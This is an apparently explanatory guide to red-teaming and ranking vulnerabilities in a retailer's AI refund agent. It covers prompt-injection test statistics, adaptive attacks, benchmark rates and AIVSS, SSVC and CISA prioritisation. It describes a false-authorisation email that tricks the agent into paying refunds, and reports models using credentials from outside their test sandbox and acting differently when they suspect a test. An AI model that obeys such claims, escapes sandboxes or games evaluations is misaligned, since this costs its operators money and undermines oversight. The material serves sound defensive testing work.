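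The access-control test is the most informative for Finding 2. A tester signs in with the agent's account and, without using the model, submits a refund request to the refund tool for an order that arrived 200 days ago. The tool issues the refund and would do so every time, so one attempt shows that only the model's judgement enforces the 30-day limit.

AI has also improved code scanning. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures when scanning Firefox. Code that passed a scan last spring may therefore fail one now, even if nobody has changed it. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, blocks requests for penetration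 testing and exploit writing, so a team that wants an AI tool for that work may have to apply for special access.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide lists further tests, in four layers, for behaviour that conventional tests miss. The application layer includes direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and agents that exceed their limits. The model layer covers attacks such as evasion and poisoned training sets. The infrastructure layer covers tampering with the supply chain, and the data layer covers problems such as exposed training data. The retailer rents its model, so it can run most of the application tests itself but has to ask the provider about much of the rest. The guide helps the team decide what to test, but the team still has to decide how often to run each test and what failure rate it can tolerate.

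### Why one pass says little

A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and most applications choose among the likely options partly at random. The agent can therefore refuse a refund on Monday and pay it on Tuesday in response to the same email. Developers can reduce the randomness, but hosted models may still vary a little, and a small change of wording can also alter the result. If a tester sends the trick email once and the agent refuses, the tester has learned only that it sometimes refuses.

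The useful measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a single test will miss the flaw 99 times out of 100. The chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over 100. Anyone can email the retailer for free, so an attacker has little reason to stop after one refusal.

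### Testing the refund email

The team first writes down the harm it is testing for. "The agent obeys the customer" is too vague, because the agent should obey a customer who asks where a parcel is. A better definition is that the refund tool pays out on an order delivered more than 30 days ago after an email falsely claims that a manager approved the refund. Two people reading the same log would then agree on whether the attack worked.

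Next, the team locks the version of every system component in the inventory. It builds a test copy in which the refund tool records payments but moves no money. The copy must also keep the agent away from real accounts, because an agent may reach outside its test environment. Help Net Security describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, where an agent could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, and an earlier version, Mythos 5, did so in 39%.

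The model named in a test may not be the one that answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. The team should check the logs to see which model produced each reply, and count refusals by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the agent.

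The test emails should also look like the retailer's real emails. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Realistic names, order numbers and spelling mistakes make the test more like normal use, though some difference may remain.

The team starts with the original email, then writes variations on it and a few emails that try to get the same refund by other means. Drawing on a study of 14 models, Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, recommends adapting the attacks and changing one variable at a time. If a tester changes the wording and the system prompt together, the team won't know which change affected the result.

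The set also needs honest emails from customers who deserve a refund. Without them, an agent that refuses everybody would get a perfect security score. AgentDojo, an open-source test framework, deals with this by measuring both usefulness and resistance to attack, as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains.

Suppose the team writes 30 versions of the attack and sends each one ten times, always in a new conversation so that earlier emails can't influence later ones. The agent pays in 12 of the 300 attempts, a success rate of 4%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. The range reflects chance, because another 300 attempts would probably give a somewhat different count.

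The 4% average doesn't show how much success depends on the wording. Suppose one wording caused seven of the payments, another caused the other five, and the remaining 28 never worked. A customer who learns the best wording then has about a 70% chance of success with each email. The team should report that figure as well as the 4%, but only after sending the wording another 50 times or so, because the best result out of 30 is partly luck and ten attempts are too few to measure it well.

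If all 300 attempts fail, the true rate could still be above zero. To find an upper limit, the team asks how high p could be before 300 failures in a row became surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a 5% chance, it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 300 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 clean attempts.

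The bound assumes 300 independent trials, but the team's 300 trials reused only 30 emails, so the team learned much less about other wordings than about those 30. Even if the 30 were a random sample of everything that customers might write, the team could say only that fewer than about 10% of wordings would have got through in a test like this one. The sample wasn't random, because a few colleagues with similar habits wrote the emails. It is usually better to send 300 different emails once each, and then repeat any that succeed.

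### Judging hundreds of replies

For the refund test, the judge can be a few lines of code that look for a payment in the tool's log. The log is better evidence than the reply because the agent may refuse the refund and pay anyway, or promise it and never call the tool. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on business workflows from the security company PromptArmor, also includes deterministic checks of outcomes, which always give the same answer for the same result.

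Some harms leave no such trace. Deciding whether a reply was rude or revealed too much about another customer requires interpretation, and reading thousands of replies is tedious. Teams therefore often use a second language model to grade the replies against written criteria. This grader also makes mistakes, and may treat quoting a harmful request as complying with it, or miss a leak that the agent has paraphrased. Its input includes the attacker's text, which could mislead the grader as well as the agent.

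A judge's small errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose the agent fails in 10 of 1,000 replies. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies will flag nine real failures and about 20 good replies. It will report a failure rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the cases it sends to staff will be false alarms.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If r is the reported rate, s the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of good replies that it flags, the estimated true rate is (r − f) / (s − f). Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 1%. The correction depends on accurate values of s and f, so staff should measure them by grading a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs to include some known failures, since a random sample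 of 100 replies might contain only one.

The 3/n rule also gives too low a bound when the judge misses failures. If the judge catches only half of them, 300 trials with no detected failures put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 2% rather than 1%.

The written criteria can be wrong too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest safety results, thezvi suspects that where Fable 5.2 scored worse on harmful requests, the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but when a new model suddenly scores worse, somebody should read a few dozen of the failures before reporting a decline.

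### Attackers who adapt

Both formulas assume that p stays the same across attempts, which is reasonable when a tester sends the same email repeatedly. But an attacker who gets a refusal reads it and tries something else, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The attacker can also choose a method the testers never considered, and the testers' clean runs give no upper bound on how often that method succeeds.

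The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effect in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters planted text meant to divert it to a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

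Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks fairly well, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model. They used a random selection of office tasks to develop the attacks and measured the results on tasks they had set aside, to avoid grading the attacks on the cases used to design them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, though nobody had tailored them to those environments.

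The same model produced both the 11% and the 81% rates. A team that had run only the known attacks would have reported a rate that was accurate for those attacks but badly misleading about the risk.

CAISI also measured five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks differed greatly. Running a malicious program was easy and serious, while the large data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email. This is a reason for the retailer to keep a separate rate for each harm rather than average late refunds with rude replies.

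When CAISI's staff tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts almost 100% if every attempt at every task has the same 57% chance of success. The actual average was lower because the tasks weren't equally vulnerable. Some attacks work nearly every time, while others hardly ever work, and repeating those achieves little.

The same pattern appeared in a later test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions and benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Applied to 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Variation between scenarios makes the formula's estimate too high. If half the scenarios had a 9.4% success rate and the other half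 were immune, the average at one attempt would be 4.7%, but the rate could never pass 50%, however many attempts attackers made. Because adaptation can also make the estimate too low, a team that wants the rate over 100 attempts should measure it.

A clean result may also fail to hold outside the conditions of the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's coding agent and recorded no successes. It also reports that a security researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Taken at face value, the 720 clean runs would have put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.4%.

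Large competitions give a better idea of what determined people can do. Dziemian (2026) describes one that Gray Swan designed with the UK and US government institutes and several AI companies, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model. Skill also varies widely. In a November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. If the retailer gives the refund test to one developer for an afternoon and nothing works, the result may reflect the developer's skill more than the agent's security.

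### What the 2026 system cards report

AI companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The retailer can use these results to help choose a model, provided it reads each rate together with the number of attempts and the kind of agent tested.

Whether Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection depends on the setting. VentureBeat notes that in results Anthropic reported in February 2026, attacks on a restricted coding agent never succeeded in 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% at one attempt. By the 200th attempt it was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

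The figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July, were much lower. The Gray Swan test used 1,130 different attacks across 28 scenarios (thespacelab.tv, *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). In a separate browser test, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the browser result as a possible solution. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate with safeguards. That bound doesn't account for attacks designed to get around the safeguards.

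OpenAI presents its results as the share of attacks resisted. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October the company scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The model therefore failed against about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones, a large difference that is easy to miss when comparing the two scores.

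Gray Swan's tracker later provided independent figures. It keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

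| Model | Attack success rate | Attempts allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 1 | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 15 | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 15 | thespacelab.tv |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 15 | thespacelab.tv |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 15 | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 15 | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 15 | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 15 | iAfrica |

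The first four rows come from Anthropic's July comparison and the last four from the tracker. The two sets of results may come from different versions of Gray Swan's test, so the small gap between Opus 5 and the Gemini models means little. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large for a version difference to explain. A retailer that moved its agent to Nemotron to save money would take on a much greater risk of injection.

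Companies' own documents are harder to compare, because a company that reports no failures may have published no tests. In May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent use. OpenAI had published tests for one kind, using known attacks, and Google had published none.

Even the best of these figures doesn't settle Finding 2, because the benchmarks measure whether a model follows text planted by a stranger, often in a web page or a document. The retailer's customer was the agent's legitimate user and told it a plausible lie about a manager. Only the retailer can test how the agent responds to such a lie with the retailer's own prompt, policies and refund tool.

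### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version the team tested, so some changes should trigger a new test automatically. If the retailer controls when a change goes live, the test should start before the change reaches customers.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The agent becomes more generous or more easily fooled | All attacks, and the honest emails |
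| Edited system prompt | A new instruction weakens an old one | All attacks, and the honest emails |
| New tool or wider permissions | An old trick has a more serious result | An access-control test of the tool, and attacks aimed at the new harm |
| New data source | Outsiders' text reaches the model by another route | Attacks placed in that source |

A model that is better overall can still be worse at what matters to a particular team. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, but also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The customer in Finding 2 used a false claim of authorisation, so a retailer that upgraded because of the benchmark might have made the refund trick easier. Prompts also belong in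 the table because, according to the same card, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

Old attacks are worth keeping when the model changes. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15 to 50% of attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on other models. But Zou warns that a fixed set of attacks creates false confidence, so each retest should include some new ones. A newly published type of attack is a good reason to retest even when the retailer has changed nothing.

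A retest after a model change should catch problems like Finding 3. If the old model is still available, the team can send 300 polite requests for late refunds, with true delivery dates, to both the old and new versions. Suppose the old version approves none and the new one approves 15. If the update had made no difference, each of those 15 approvals would have been equally likely to come from either version, and the chance of all 15 coming from the new one would be about 1 in 33,000. Honest customers don't adapt to defeat the agent, so simple statistics work better here than for Finding 2.

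The daily test emails remain the way to catch changes the provider doesn't announce, and even a small set can do it. If the agent starts approving 5% of late requests, sending 20 such requests a day gives a 64% chance of seeing at least one bad approval on the first day and an 87% chance within two days.

### When a repaired finding may close

The ordinary retest is enough for Finding 1. A repair to Finding 2 needs a longer closure test, because the system could refuse the original email once by chance.

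Suppose the payments team has added a date check to the refund tool. The tester first calls the tool without the model, for orders delivered 29, 30, 31 and 200 days ago. The tool should refund the first two orders and reject the others. This is conventional code, so it is usually enough to test each date once and add a few edge cases, such as an order with no recorded delivery date.

The tester then sends the complete system the emails that worked before. The best wording used to succeed about 70% of the time, so three failures in a row would be unlikely (about 3%) if nothing had changed. Three failures would show only that the rate had fallen. If the retailer has decided that the rate must be below 1%, it needs about 300 attempts without a payment. The team should choose that threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to stop at the first convenient number.

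After that, someone who knows how the repair works gets a fixed period, perhaps two days, to defeat it. Persuasion won't get past the date check, but the tester might get the agent to refund a recent order that the customer never returned, or to refund the same order twice. If the tester finds another way to get the same late refund, Finding 2 stays open. A different harm with a different remedy becomes a new finding. The team also repeats the honest emails to check that customers whose parcels arrived last week can still get refunds.

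The closure record should separate what the agent tried to do from what the tool allowed. The agent may still request a payment based on the false approval in 4% of attempts, even though the tool blocks it each time. The team can close the finding because the late refunds have stopped, but it should record the 4% beside it. That figure would matter if the retailer later gave the same agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, which wouldn't have a delivery date to check.

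## How to rank findings and set deadlines

The retailer knows from its tests how often the refund email works, but not whether to deal with it before the vulnerable orchestration library, or how long either can wait. The library's flaw has a public CVE record with a severity score, but the refund email has no such record, and the late refunds don't involve an attacker. To put all three in one queue, the team needs either a score that covers AI systems or a set of questions it can ask about any finding.

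### How AIVSS calculates a score

OWASP designed AIVSS to provide such a score for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. Spektion (2026), a security vendor, still described that version as current in the middle of the year, and no later one appears to have come out by early December. The score takes two steps:

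Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The CVSS score must come from version 4.0. OWASP rules out version 3.1 because version 4.0 rates harm to connected systems separately, and a compromised agent often does its damage in those systems.

The first bracket is the distance between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The product of the next two terms is the fraction of that distance to add. If the product is 0.5, the score moves halfway to 10. A flaw that starts at 2 can therefore gain up to 8 points, while one that starts at 9.4 can gain at most 0.6.

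For the factor sum, an assessor scores each of ten characteristics of the agent as 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The table shows OWASP's scores for one of its examples and the scores that the retailer's team might give its refund agent.

| Factor | What earns a full point | OWASP's goal-manipulation example | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production without a person's approval | 0.5 | 1 |
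| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language text directly drives its plans and tool use | 1 | 1 |
| Context | It bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely, with weak limits | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory between sessions | 1 | 0 |
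| Identity | It can take on different roles or permissions while running | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works with many other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its own tools, code or control flow | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because an attack on an agent is often just text, which anyone can copy and reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has tested and can enforce. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so High starts at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

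In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal, without triggering any monitoring, until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack takes skill and does little damage. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the finding from Low to High.

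OWASP treats an uplift this large as a sign that the main risk comes from how the organisation has deployed the agent, and recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. That is sensible in general, but this assistant has no relevant tools to remove. A High score also seems hard to justify when nearly half of its points come from language, memory and unpredictability, which many ordinary chatbots share, and the harm is still only some inaccurate answers.

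### Scoring the refund email

The retailer's team gives Finding 2 a CVSS score of 5.3. An attacker can send the email from anywhere and the trick is simple, but the attacker needs an order with the retailer, which the team counts as a low level of privilege. The direct effect is a limited loss of integrity, because the system records a refund it should have refused.

With a factor sum of 4.5, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 2.05. The total is 7.35, which rounds to 7.4 (High). A customer has already used the trick, so the team could choose a threat multiplier of 1.00, but the score would still round to 7.4.

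If staff had to approve every refund, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0 and the factor sum to 3.5. The uplift would then be 1.60 and the score 6.9, which is Medium. The score should fall, because the same email could no longer trigger a refund by itself.

However, a small difference in scoring could reverse the change of band. A second assessor might give the agent half a point for persistence because it holds the conversation in memory while it works. The score with approval would then be 7.1, and the finding would be High again. Two careful assessors could easily disagree over that half point, and if the programme ties deadlines to bands, the finding's deadline would depend on who scored it.

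The formula doesn't help much with the other findings. If the CVE record for the orchestration library gives a CVSS score of 9.3, the same agent factors raise it to 9.6, but both scores are Critical. Finding 3 has no attacker, so it has no CVSS score to start from.

### Problems with the formula

OWASP scores an example of each of its ten core risks. Under CVSS, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. A team that handles Critical findings first would start with seven instead of three, and would have no better basis for choosing which of them to fix first.

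The uplift barely changes the order of findings either. OWASP says it can reshuffle them significantly, but only one pair changes places in OWASP's own examples, with cascading failures overtaking identity impersonation. The formula mostly raises the other scores without reordering them. However, these examples describe powerful agents with no safeguards. A company's real list would probably include weaker agents and have more widely spread scores.

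OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the final score can fall below it because the mitigation factor applies to the whole total, including the CVSS part. If the retailer adds a date check to the refund tool and rates it as a strong safeguard, Finding 2 drops to 4.9, below its CVSS score of 5.3. OWASP's example of tool misuse, in which an attacker makes an agent infect internal systems, has a CVSS score of 9.4, but strong safeguards would reduce its final score from 9.9 to 6.6. A lower score isn't wrong in itself, because a good safeguard should reduce the priority of a finding, but a manager who believes that the CVSS score is a floor will misread the result.

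Assessors can also count one safeguard twice. Staff approval lowers the autonomy factor, and the method does not prevent the team from also treating it as a mitigation. Finding 2 would score 6.9 if the team counted approval once. Counting it twice would lower the score to 5.7 if the team called approval a partial safeguard, or 4.6 if it called it a strong one. Double counting can also raise scores. OWASP asks assessors to consider everything an agent can reach through its tools when they rate harm to connected systems under CVSS, and the tools factor then adds points for the same access.

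The formula also treats randomness oddly. The real agent paid out on the refund email in 4% of test attempts and scores 7.4. An agent that paid out every time would be predictable and could get 0 for non-determinism, which would lower its score to 6.9. Unpredictable behaviour does make a system harder to assess, but the formula leaves out the attack success rate, which is the most useful thing the team learned from its tests.

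OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It says the scores are ordinal, so they can rank findings but the gaps between them have no fixed size. It therefore advises teams not to average them, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent. This warning is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with a formula that adds and multiplies those same numbers. OWASP also calls the 0.67 for strong safeguards a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well safeguards work. The ten factors count equally, even though an agent's freedom to pay out money surely matters more to the retailer than its memory.

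For now, the list of factors in AIVSS is more useful than the score. An assessor can use it as a reminder to ask about approval, tools, memory and logs, and most of the answers are already in the retailer's inventory. If the retailer reports an AIVSS score, it should record the inputs beside it and count each safeguard only once.

### Decisions instead of scores

OWASP's team is also working on a version of SSVC for agents, intended to complement AIVSS. SSVC avoids several of the problems above because it relies on a few judgements and never multiplies them.

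The retailer can already try CISA's SSVC questions on Finding 2. A customer has received a refund this way, which counts as exploitation. The attacker gains only partial control, but can automate the attack with a short program that sends the emails. The agent supports the retailer's business but isn't essential to it, and a wrong refund does little harm to the public. Those answers point to Attend, the second most urgent of the four outcomes. An analyst can explain that result to the payments team in a minute, but would find a score of 7.4 harder to explain.

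Using several systems at once is unlikely to settle how findings should be ranked. Koscinski and colleagues found very low agreement among four systems, and the type of weakness made no consistent difference to how well they agreed. Each system also put many vulnerabilities into a few categories, so a team would still struggle to choose among those at the top. However, CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers were later found to have exploited. The study covered Microsoft's ordinary software and did not include AIVSS, so how well AIVSS predicts real attacks is unknown. A team should probably choose one method, apply it to every finding and check its results against what later happens.

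### How many CVEs there are, and how many matter

Ranking has become more important because the number of CVEs has roughly doubled in a year. In February 2026, FIRST expected about 59,000 for the year, though its 90% range extended to nearly 118,000 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). By June it had raised the estimate to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Both estimates were far too low. Two counts from mid-November were close to 100,000 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026) gives an earlier count from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

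| Who counted | Period | CVEs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | All of 2025 | 49,972 | Computer Weekly |
| CVE.ICU, a tracking website | All of 2025 | 48,150 | Cornelißen |
| NVD | January to late July 2026 | 45,207 | Business Standard |
| CVE.ICU | January to 14 November 2026 | 97,664 | Cornelißen |
| VulnCheck, a security company | January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | Cornelißen |

These counts differ by less than 4% when they cover the same period, and most of the remaining difference comes from their different dates. However, the July figure implies that organisations published about 15,000 CVEs a month from then until mid-November, well above the 10,740 that Google counted for August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Publication probably sped up in the autumn, since Microsoft alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in November. Differences in counting may also contribute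 to the gap. Help Net Security notes that VulnCheck and GitHub have been adding records for old flaws, which inflates the totals.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI tools. Many of these people work for the company that makes the software. Google's own staff, for example, reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to its Chrome browser.

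Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws these searches find. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck estimates this share at a steady 1.4% or so and added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones during the year. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its count covers only flaws that became public and were attacked within the period, while VulnCheck's additions may include older ones. CISA's KEV catalogue had shown no increase by July.

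Even at a steady 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company Recorded Future reports an average that fell from 72 hours to 24. The two companies can't be measuring the same set of flaws, but both found a large drop. A team therefore has to find more urgent flaws among many more harmless ones, and has less time to do it.

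More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on this problem in July 2026. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued there that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list doesn't by itself mean that defenders are losing control. Ray Carney of Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, said that a CVE record confirms a flaw but doesn't establish whether an organisation should fix it first. Participants generally saw triage as the main bottleneck. They reported more duplicates and false alarms, often in polished reports that take longer to reject. They reached no clear agreement on wider changes to the programme.

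At the forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI models used to rank findings may exaggerate severity when asked directly for a score, and do better when they assess each CVSS attribute against written criteria. The retailer could have a model draft the ratings this way and have an analyst check the answers that determine the deadline.

### What the National Vulnerability Database no longer adds

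The NVD used to help with ranking by adding a severity score and a list of affected products to CVE records. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the three groups that NIST has given priority since April 2026: flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software the US government uses, and flaws in critical software. The official definition of critical software covers operating systems, web browsers, identity systems, network controls, backup tools and similar products, but has no category for AI.

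Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the NVD's backlog had kept growing. NIST moved the backlogged CVEs from before March 2026, none of which were in the KEV catalogue, into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped reanalysing changed records unless it knows of a change that affects its own data.

The retailer's orchestration library may well fall outside all three groups. It could qualify if a government agency uses it or a product on the critical list depends on it. If it doesn't qualify, a mistake in the CNA's severity score or product list may go uncorrected. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular CVE, but NIST promises to do it only as resources allow. When a flaw may need repair within days, the retailer is better off checking the installed version itself than waiting for NIST.

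### CISA's four questions

In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that bases US federal agencies' repair deadlines on a few facts about each flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from outside the organisation's network?
- Is the flaw's CVE identifier in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

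CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to answer the first, using its own inventory. These answers don't depend on NIST, which means agencies can still use them for flaws the NVD no longer analyses.

The answers can combine in 16 ways. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) groups them by deadline.

| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a search for signs of a break-in | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
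| 3 days | Some other dangerous combinations, such as an exposed system with a flaw that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the KEV catalogue, and several serious combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an internal system with a flaw that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control |
| Next major upgrade | All four answers are favourable |

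The previous directive gave agencies two weeks to fix each recent flaw in the KEV catalogue, whatever the system. The new one requires faster fixes for a few flaws and lets agencies postpone many others. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

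The deadlines also move when the facts change. An agency may get more time if it takes a server off the public internet, and less if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. For the most urgent work, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says staff should decide within two hours of a listing whether to search for intruders, and report what they found within 72 hours.

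Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet, but some may miss them. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and warns companies against treating them as a schedule for everyone.

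The directive doesn't bind the retailer, but some of its suppliers may have to follow similar rules. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. CISA encourages private companies to adopt the approach.

Suppose outsiders can reach the agent's server over the internet, an attacker can automate the attack on the orchestration library, and nobody has reported real attacks. The library then falls into the three-day group. If CISA later adds the flaw to the catalogue, the retailer should also check whether someone has already broken in.

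### Findings that the public signals miss

The same questions work badly for the retailer's other findings, as the public signals almost all depend on a CVE identifier.

| Signal | Finding 1: library flaw | Finding 2: refund email | Finding 3: late refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.3 in the CVE record | 5.3, if the team works it out | No score, because there is no attacker |
| AIVSS | 9.6 | 7.4 | No score |
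| EPSS | A daily estimate | None | None |
| KEV catalogue | Not listed, but could be | Can't be listed | Can't be listed |
| CISA's published answers | Available | None | None |

A scanner dashboard sorted by these signals would put Finding 1 at the top and might omit the other two. But only the other two have cost the retailer anything so far. An empty EPSS field means only that nobody has made an estimate, so the team shouldn't read it as a low probability.

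Many findings will have no CVE entry. Help Net Security points out that staff now use AI assistants to produce small applications on demand, and that flaws in these applications never reach a CVE registry. The same is true of most flaws in an organisation's own prompts, permissions and tools.

Even a CVE doesn't help much if there is no patch. CISA only adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue if it has a clear remedy, and Wiley Rein notes that CISA's guidance for the directive doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. A deadline for installing an update is no use for Finding 2, because no update will stop the model from treating a false claim as true.

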